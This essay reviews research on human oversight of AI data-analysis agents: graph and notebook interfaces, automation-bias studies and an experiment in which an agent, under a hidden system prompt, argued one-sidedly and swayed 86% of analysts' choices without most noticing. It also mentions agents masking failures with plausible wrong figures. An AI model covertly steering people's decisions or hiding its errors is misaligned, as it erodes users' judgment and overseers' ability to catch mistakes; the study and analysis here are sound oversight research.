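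The missing filter shows a weakness of graphs, which have no box for a step the AI left out. The task was to find the ten highest-paid current employees, and the AI included people on leave, though every operation in the graph was reasonable. With only six people judging each analysis in each condition, these differences could easily be chance. Yet 10 of the 12 participants said the graph made them more confident that the results were correct. Participants also found it much less tiring than reading code, which is a benefit if it means they check the analysis at all.

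WaitGPT draws a graph of code that the AI has written. In BobFlow, the agent builds the analysis as a graph. It adds, changes and removes boxes on a canvas, and the software runs them. The analyst can edit a box directly, see statistics for its output, or return to any earlier version.

*TexeraAgent*, a workshop paper by Bai, Huang and Li on the same system, gives an example in which an analyst, Alice, asks for the average rating of each film genre. The agent joins a table of films to a table of ratings, finds that many ratings are missing, and adds a box that drops those rows. Alice sees in the join's statistics that about 20% of the rows have no rating. She follows the graph to the box that drops them and tells the agent to treat missing ratings as zero. The agent makes the change in a new branch, and the averages fall by 0.6.

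The graph helped by exposing a choice that a final table of averages would have hidden. But Alice's correction is probably a mistake. A missing rating doesn't mean that people disliked the film, and counting it as zero lowers the average for any genre with many missing ratings. To judge the agent's choice, she also needed to know what a blank rating meant.

With GPT-5.2, the graph-building agent scored 79% on a benchmark of 104 data science tasks, compared with 68% for an agent that wrote scripts. That is a good reason to have agents build graphs, but the agents worked alone, so the test doesn't show whether people find more errors in a graph than in a script.

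A graph of every operation becomes crowded when an agent pursues several questions at once. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a timeline in which each data column is a line that runs through the plans and findings that use it. This could expose information that the agent ignored. If the line for return dates never reached the finding about the bakery's return rate, the owner might wonder whether the agent had checked when customers sent the tins back. Participants gave AdaLens an average score of 87 out of 100 for ease of use, which doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

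### From a mark on a chart to the code

People often notice a problem in a chart before they know which code to read. When an analyst marks part of a chart with marimo-lens and asks about it, the software finds the cell that produced the chart and follows the notebook's dependency graph back to the cells that fed into it. It then gives the agent the code from these cells along with the marked image. The agent's answer appears in the notebook, and the analyst can reopen the request later to check or refine it. PISTA similarly lets users trace a spreadsheet result to its formula.

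*Point, Revise, Review* demonstrates this with open data from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The analyst marks a dense cluster of drawings and asks, "What is happening here?" The agent returns a timeline that covers the years 1925 to 1945 and peaks at 4,375 drawings in 1936. Of the 18,128 drawings in that period, all but 34 are linked to the Index of American Design.

The analyst marks the peak and asks whether a few prolific artists account for it. They don't, since the most frequent creator made only 1.9% of the works and it takes 79 creators to reach half. The agent also returns a sample of 24 works. The analyst notices that pieces by different people look alike and asks what connects them. All 24 have the same credit line and department code. The agent adds a historical source that describes the Index as a New Deal project in which nearly 400 artists made pictures of American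 design.

The software gives the agent at most 24,000 characters of code from up to 64 cells, starting with the cells closest to the chart. It reports when it has left something out, and the agent can still explore the rest of the notebook. But in a long analysis, the cells that load and filter the data tend to be furthest from the chart, so they are likely to be left out first. The link also relies on marimo's variable tracking, which misses changes to a variable's contents, so it could skip a cell that added a price to the charted list.

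The demonstration covers one analysis in one notebook with one agent configuration. Its developers write that the effects on accuracy, efficiency and understanding "remain to be established".

The bakery's owner could use such a link if she had a plot of the number of days between each order and its return. The orders matched to last year's returns would appear as a small cluster far below zero, and she could mark the cluster and go straight to the join. But the agent gave her a single percentage, so she would first have to think of asking for the plot.

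## Why reviewers accept wrong output

The bakery's owner could have found out in several ways that 10.8% was wrong, and a row count alone would have raised doubts. She could still easily have pasted the figure into an email. Researchers who study pilots, plant operators and doctors have proposed several reasons why people accept wrong output. She may have been paying attention to something else. The agent may have been right so often that she stopped expecting mistakes, and the few that remained may have been hard to spot. Or she may have lost the skills needed to check the work.

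### Attention that goes elsewhere

Much of the classic evidence comes from simulated cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some volunteers a very reliable but imperfect automated aid that monitored a flight task and recommended actions. Volunteers without the aid monitored the task better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always accurate.

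Mosier and Skitka argued that people use the machine's advice as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention also plays a central part. They linked automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks to do at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

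Some people seem to miss contrary evidence because they take the shortcut and never look at it, and others because they look at it while their attention is elsewhere. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), which concerns software that advises doctors on prescriptions, cites research in which people who checked more made fewer errors of commission. It also cites experiments in which participants opened enough information to see that the software was wrong but made the error anyway. The bakery's owner might likewise scroll past "800 orders" and "830 rows" while serving a customer and not notice that the numbers differ.

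Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, blame too little work rather than too much. They propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a light workload. Their account suggests that someone supervising an agent should find more to do, whereas the overload account suggests putting other tasks aside.

Watching for rare faults is hard even without competing tasks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential essay on industrial control rooms, cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can similarly click through approval prompts without noticing what they are approving. Reading a finished analysis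 is less monotonous, so the half-hour limit probably doesn't apply to it directly.

### A long run of right answers

If an agent's last thirty answers were right, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues built up this kind of trust among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

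| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drops are very large, but they are measured against results with correct advice rather than no advice, so they include any help the correct suggestions gave. Every radiologist also saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those ten contributed to the drops.

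Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that more accurate software may reduce total errors while making clinicians worse at catching those that remain.

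Apart from trust, reviewers accept wrong output because mistakes get harder to see as agents improve, since the obvious ones disappear first. Bainbridge noticed something similar in factories, where automatic controls compensated for a developing fault and so hid it until it was beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but an agent that repairs every crash and then returns a plausible wrong number hides its failure.

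Confident writing may also lead reviewers to accept wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluent language of generative models makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias, but this doesn't establish whether the model's prose caused it.

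### Skills that fade

People who supervise a machine stop practising the work it has taken over, and Bainbridge argues that their manual and mental skills both decline as a result. An operator who has spent months watching an automated plant may handle it like a beginner when he has to take over. He usually has to do so when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Knowledge is also harder to recall when it is rarely used, and people develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked.

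Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one. An analyst who opens a finished notebook has no such picture of the analysis. She didn't see the blank order numbers when they first appeared, and she has to reconstruct why each step is there.

In 1983, most people monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the industry relied on skills that later generations would not acquire. Data analysis is probably in a similar position, because most people who now review agents' code learned to write their own. This is an argument by analogy, though, and her essay contains no measurements of how quickly skills decline.

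Bainbridge also thought that monitoring was sometimes impossible in principle. If a company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and 10.8% looks acceptable. But she was writing about machines that an operator had to check in real time. The bakery's owner can stop, count the rows and find a return slip, which is much easier than doing the whole analysis herself.

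### Cadets and strangers identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

After five practice rounds, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft and some of its features were obscured. They answered, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

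Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and the cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9%). The 1,592 and 516 rounds include those in which the AI was right. A model limited to rounds with wrong AI advice predicted rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

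The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the recommendation came from an extensively tested source, while the description of the source made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better judgement.

That may be right, but the experiment didn't vary anyone's training. The cadets were mostly male and volunteered for a little course credit. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did, and ChatGPT came out in between. The most important difference may be that cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so some of the public's errors may have come from sensibly taking its advice.

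The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These rates are hard to interpret because only about half the advice was correct. The public's rate comes from 718 rejections in 1,592 rounds, but only roughly 800 of those rounds had correct advice. The 718 almost certainly include people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change.

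### Pathologists counting tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both sessions, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

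The AI improved the estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

But some estimates got worse in a way that could matter to a patient. One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of medical studies found rates of 6% to 11% for the same kind of reversal.

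The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it understates how often experts gave way when the AI could have misled them. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and an expert who says 24% one day may well say 27% two weeks later, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI's influence.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far experts moved towards the AI. If $I$ is the expert's first estimate, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the expert's final one, their measure of reliance is

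$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}.$$

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway to the AI's figure, so $R$ is 0.5. The average $R$ was 0.51. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates, and more if they felt confident while using it.

### Time pressure and experience

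Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong output. In the pathology study, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, but experts abandoned the same number of correct judgements in each condition, 19 of 280. Those 19 estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe bias. With so few cases and such widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

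Earlier experiments also found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which it increased reliance on automation, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which it reduced reliance. Perhaps the effect depends on what people skip to save time. People who have already formed their own view can ignore the advice, while those who see the machine's answer first, as users of a data analysis agent usually do, can skip checking it. None of these studies tested that explanation.

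Relying more on the AI under time pressure can be reasonable. The pathologists' own estimates got worse when they were rushed, so it made sense to give the AI's estimates more weight.

Experience can reduce automation bias but doesn't remove it. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Experts who rely less on AI may also ignore good advice.

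The disagreement over training is more serious. Kahn and colleagues are hopeful about it, but their study can't settle the matter, and knowing more about AI did not predict fewer errors once they had accounted for the other differences between participants. Knowing about AI is also different from knowing the subject. (How far expert data analysts follow their agents is a separate question.)

### When a better agent gets a worse reviewer

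Simple arithmetic shows how much falling vigilance could matter. Let $e$ be the share of an agent's analyses that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong analyses that the reviewer rejects, and $f$ the share of right analyses that she rejects by mistake. Of everything she accepts, the share that is wrong is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct work. Her company then buys a better agent that is wrong only 2% of the time. Because errors are now rare, she relaxes and catches only 20% of them. For every 1,000 analyses, these invented rates give:

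| | Old agent | New agent, same vigilance | New agent, less vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong analyses | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong analyses she accepts | 40 | 8 | 16 |
| Right analyses she accepts | 855 | 931 | 931 |
| Wrong share of what she accepts | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Share of her rejections that were justified | 57% | 20% | 8% |

The new agent makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the share of accepted analyses that are wrong falls by a factor of only 2.6. This is still an improvement. Even if the reviewer caught none of the new agent's errors, the share would be 2.1%, lower than it was with the old agent. But a company with a very careful reviewer could end up worse off. If she had caught 90% of the old agent's errors, 1.2% of accepted analyses would have been wrong. If she then became less careful and caught only 20% of the new agent's errors, that share would rise to 1.7%.

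The last row suggests why she might relax. More than half of her rejections were justified with the old agent, but four out of five are false alarms with the new one, even if she is as vigilant as before. Each false alarm may take her an hour and require an apologetic message to a colleague, so she gradually learns that her doubts are usually wrong.

Errors differ in how serious they are and how easy they are to spot, but the model treats them all the same. If the new agent's few errors are subtler, the reviewer could catch a smaller share of them while working just as hard, so a falling detection rate doesn't prove automation bias.

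### Bias or reasonable trust

Nobody should check everything. A check is worth making if

$$e \times d \times L > c,$$

where $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the check. Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time and a check would catch 60% of its errors. If a wrong return rate would cost the bakery $500, the check is worth $6, and the owner can reasonably skip it if it takes half an hour. If the figure is going into a loan application and a mistake would cost $20,000, the same check is worth $240. In the first case, accepting a wrong figure would be bad luck. In the second, skipping the check would be over-reliance, even if the figure turned out to be right.

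An experiment on bias has to include correct output as well as wrong output. Someone who rejects a fifth of all analyses at random will reject about a fifth of the wrong ones, so the rate at which people accept wrong output can't demonstrate bias on its own.

Participants also need to know how reliable the AI is. In the aircraft study, half the advice was wrong even when the researchers described its source as extensively tested, so participants who trusted that description were responding sensibly to misleading information. Researchers should also record whether participants could have found the contrary evidence, whether they looked at it and how long this took. These measurements would distinguish people who never checked from those who checked and missed the problem, and show whether checking was worth the effort.

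Even strong reliance on an AI may be justified. Averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates is a good policy, so the pathologists' typical move of about halfway towards the AI's estimate isn't evidence of bias by itself. Better evidence is that they still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less, when it was worse than their own. But they couldn't be certain which estimate was worse.

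The researchers also need to know what people would have concluded without the AI. To find out whether an agent's figure of 10.8% misled bakery owners, they would have to ask similar owners to work out the return rate themselves from the same two tables. If those owners made the same mistakes, the agent would have been wrong but wouldn't have biased anyone.

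## How far expert analysts follow their agents

Randomising the agent's opinion removes the need for such a comparison. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each owner's agent argued for counting orders or for counting tins. If the owners ignored their agents, the two groups would make much the same choices, so any large difference would have to come from the agents, whatever the owners would have done alone.

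*Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports an experiment on 50 professional analysts. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure.

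### Five decisions about a farm service

The analysts worked for a fictional agricultural cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, about 40% of members had enrolled, and the board had not defined productivity.

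Farms chose whether to enrol, so in a simple comparison, the habits of keen farmers could look like an effect of the advice. All 50 analysts had passed a test in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. About 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. However, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, notes that nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and that the participants were new to the subject of farming.

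To estimate the effect of the service, each analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options. The invented numbers below show how each choice could move the estimate across the board's threshold.

| Decision | Options | Example | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Harvests rise 5% and costs rise 3% | 5% or about 2% |
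| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | See below | 5% or 2% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Enrolled farms gain 5%, and the other 60% would gain 1% | 5% or 2.6% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | Nine small farms gain 5%, and one farm with half the crop gains nothing | 4.5% or 2.5% |

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. If harvests grew by 9% on farms enrolled in the service and 4% on the others, the method attributes the extra 5 percentage points to the service. It assumes harvests in both groups would have grown equally without the service. A levels adjustment compares the groups' harvests directly and adjusts for recorded differences such as soil. If enrolled farms harvest 7% more and better soil accounts for 5 points of that, the method attributes the remaining 2 to the service. It assumes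 the records cover every important difference between the groups that affects harvests.

The fifth decision was the recommendation. Analysts could advise the board to roll out the service, discontinue it, or compromise on a one-year trial.

### How the agent made its case

A coin flip for each analyst and each decision determined which option the agent would prefer. The researchers put these preferences in the system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't see. According to KIberblick, the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to drop a preference if the data clearly contradicted it.

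The analysts worked for about an hour in a browser version of VS Code, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. None of them suspected that anyone had chosen the agent's opinions in advance.

The agent influenced the analysts by "making the case for only one option", as the researchers put it, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. In 77% of the decisions, it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

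### What to compare 86% with

If a fair coin decides which of two options the agent recommends to each analyst, analysts who ignore the agent will still match its recommendation about half the time, whatever they prefer. For example, if all 50 had picked yield per hectare without listening to the agent, it would have recommended that option to about 25 of them. The baseline is therefore 50%.

The study's main measure is the flip rate, which is how much more often analysts chose option A when the agent leaned towards A than when it leaned towards B. If both leans are equally common, the share of choices that match the agent's lean is

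$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(A \mid \text{lean A}) + 1 - P(A \mid \text{lean B})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{flip rate}).$$

The flip rate was 72 percentage points, and (1 + 0.72)/2 gives the 86%. If no analyst deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin determined 72% of the choices. The other 28% reflected the analysts' own preferences, and half of those matched the agent by chance.

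Analysts' unaided choices do matter for estimating how many choices the agent changed. The coin would have landed on the analyst's preferred option half the time anyway, so on the same reasoning the agent changed about 36% of the choices. An ordinary agent with fixed habits could change more or fewer, depending on how often its habits match what analysts would have done. Eleven other people did the task without AI, too few to show what analysts normally prefer. If seven of them chose yield per hectare, the true share among such analysts could be from about 31% to 89%.

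The agents influenced several kinds of choice. Zhang and Coston, who cite the study in their work on prediction targets, report 92% for the outcome measure. That leaves an average of about 84% for the comparison method, the farms covered and the weighting.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four effects to test:

| What the agent's lean might change | Effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
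| Choice of option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side the analyst had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

The second row covers analysts who had already taken a position. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time. The 53-point difference implies that they switched about 7% of the time when it agreed. So the agent influenced analysts who already had a position as well as those who didn't, although analysts often had none.

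The direct effect on the recommendation was smaller and could be due to chance. But the agent could influence the recommendation without arguing about it. Using only the leans on the four earlier decisions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the improvement amounts to about ten people at most. The result is still plausible, because once four choices have put the estimate at 2% or at 5%, the board's threshold largely determines the recommendation.

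### Whose reasons they were

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent on everything were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

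新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling this classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent's arguments were visible on the screen and the analysts could have replied to them.

The 15% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who justify a choice usually give their reason without saying where they got it. An analyst who learned about difference-in-differences from a textbook wouldn't mention the textbook either. Some analysts may have known where an argument came from and adopted it because it convinced them. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

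The results do support Turner's narrower conclusion that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A manager who read 50 sincere justifications, most of which didn't mention an agent, could not tell that a coin flip had decided most of the choices.

### Whether following is a mistake

An analyst could defend choosing yield per hectare. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the common definition of over-reliance as either adopting a wrong output or delegating when delegation is undesirable. The first part can't apply when both options are defensible, so the question is whether analysts should have delegated these decisions.

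Expert analysts can sometimes reasonably follow an agent's suggestions. An analyst with no view on weighting loses little by accepting a sensible suggestion, and changing one's mind after a good argument is normally a virtue. Few people would call it a failure of judgement if the argument had come from a colleague.

A coin flip decided which option the agent favored, regardless of what suited the farms. The agent persuaded most analysts to choose that option, so their agreement is almost no evidence of which option suited the cooperative. An analyst who weighed both options on their merits would have disagreed with the agent about half the time, but these analysts disagreed 14% of the time.

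The choice of outcome measure is the clearest example of a decision nobody should have delegated. Whether productivity means harvest per hectare or harvest per dollar depends on what the board wants to achieve, which neither the agent nor the analyst can learn from the data. In ordinary work, the analyst could ask the board or report both figures. Yet analysts followed the agent more often on this choice than on any other. A reviewer would probably miss the problem too. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors will find none.

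### When many analysts share one agent

In the experiment, different analysts had agents that favored different sides, so their reports leaned in different directions. In ordinary use, the agents would mostly lean the same way. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

If analysts working alone split evenly on each of the four analytical decisions, two of them would make the same four choices only one time in 16, or about 6%. If both used the same agent, it favored the same choices for each of them, and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any one decision with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, and on all four about 33% of the time. A client who paid for a second opinion would naturally take the match as confirmation, although much of the agreement came from the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*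 (2026), another Chinese report, the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and add that it could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

The 33% figure is only an illustration, since an agent that isn't told to take a side may argue less persistently. Uniform choices also have some value, because two years of results are easier to compare if both use the same outcome measure. Different models or prompts can still produce different answers, as they did when agents worked alone.

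A model's mistakes do more damage when many analysts adopt them. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in this experiment, was one of the six older models that never wrote suitable code for the child-welfare hotline. If several agencies used Opus 4.8 and their analysts deferred to it as readily as these did, they could all build the same invalid model and cite one another as support. Analysts may also keep the model's habits after they stop using it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less varied ideas and similar phrasing, even once they had stopped.

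### A study by the company that sells the agent

Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and the third was in its fellows programme. They designed the task, instructed the agent and decided how to score the results, so an independent repetition would be useful, preferably with another company's agent.

It's unclear how commercial interest would bias the main result. Experts deferring to Claude is awkward for a company whose customers want people in charge, but it also suggests that Claude argues well. A second comparison is more clearly good for business. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes without AI to 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, so the 55% is presumably six of them. The two groups also differed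 in experience, so the gap can't all be due to the AI.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants, a third of the total, had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a method after they have seen the data, and registering late weakens that protection. This does little to weaken the evidence for a 72-point effect, but it would matter more if the argument depended on the borderline result for the recommendation.

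The study's design limits the result more than its sponsor does. The hidden prompt told the agent to take a side, so the study measures how far an agent that advocates one option can lead experts, not how far an ordinary agent does. The 91% figure suggests that ordinary agents also have strong tendencies, though. The researchers used one task with synthetic data, and no real farm depended on the outcome. An agronomist who had spent years arguing about yield per hectare might have been much harder to persuade.

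Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But all the participants had passed the same test, and 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from expertise.

The hidden prompt resembles the system prompts that vendors and employers, who have opinions of their own, write for the agents analysts use. Miao and colleagues found that a persona in the system prompt shifted the findings of agents working without people. In this study, most of the prompt's slant still reached the report even though a trained analyst took part in every decision.

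### Experts and work that is wrong

The coin-flip study involved choices with two good answers, so it can't show how well experts catch bad answers. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known error in an agent's analysis and counting how many reviewers find it.

The closest figures for data analysis come from two 2024 studies. In Xie and colleagues' study, students who saw only the code correctly judged 58% of faulty analyses. In Gu and colleagues' study, analysts noticed a possible problem in 72% of their checks on wrong answers. Participants in both studies were told to look for mistakes, so detection in ordinary work is probably lower. The programmers who let through Anthropic's planted commands were approving actions rather than reviewing results.

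More recent experiments are larger or more realistic, but they don't measure the same thing. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions but were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

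The drop in accuracy is partly due to the choice of questions and doesn't show how much accuracy would drop in ordinary use. The unwillingness to decline to answer is more relevant to analysts, because the correct conclusion is often that the data are inconclusive. If the cooperative's estimate is 5% under one defensible method and 2% under another, an honest analyst might report both and recommend the one-year trial. An agent that argues fluently for 5% makes the analyst less likely to do so.

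Ma, Khape and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a task closer to an analyst's job. They asked 20 professionals with varying data science skills to think aloud while using the same agent on the same hiring assessment, which a major American company uses. Participants who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less.

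The researchers didn't assign people to delegate, so weaker analysts, who would have made mistakes anyway, may have delegated more. They also didn't plant errors, so there is no detection rate.

Expertise seems to have helped in this study but not in Herdagdelen and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues' participants differed more in skill, whereas Herdagdelen and colleagues' 50 participants had all passed a test. The tasks also called for different abilities. Experts can check an invalid solution step by step and find the one that fails, but every step works in an analysis based on yield per hectare, so they have to think of yield per dollar themselves.

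## Interventions meant to reduce over-reliance

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept a machine's advice. For example, an interface could have analysts say how they would measure yield before it shows them the agent's argument for yield per hectare. This could lead them to think of yield per dollar.

### Answering before the agent does

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

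In one forcing design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In a second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
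| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly helped people when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion over making them wait 30 seconds for it.

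Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain when the AI was wrong. At these rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, it would prevent about one mistake in every 100 answers and cause nearly five. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest saving forcing for steps where agents often go wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

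People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable people find it. But average preference ratings did not differ significantly, at 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary ones. Some of the correlation may arise because more trusting people both like an AI and follow it.

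Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got the whole replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

In a notebook, answering first could mean stating what a result should look like before it appears. Before the bakery's agent joins the orders to the returns, the notebook could prompt the owner for the number of rows she expects. She has 800 orders and wants one row for each, so she types 800. The join produces 830, and the software can flag the mismatch even if she is busy with a customer. Before seeing the return rate, she might enter "3% to 6%", so 10.8% would surprise her. For a question about a loyalty card, she could say whether she expects spending to rise or fall,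 though a wrong analysis will often get the direction right by luck.

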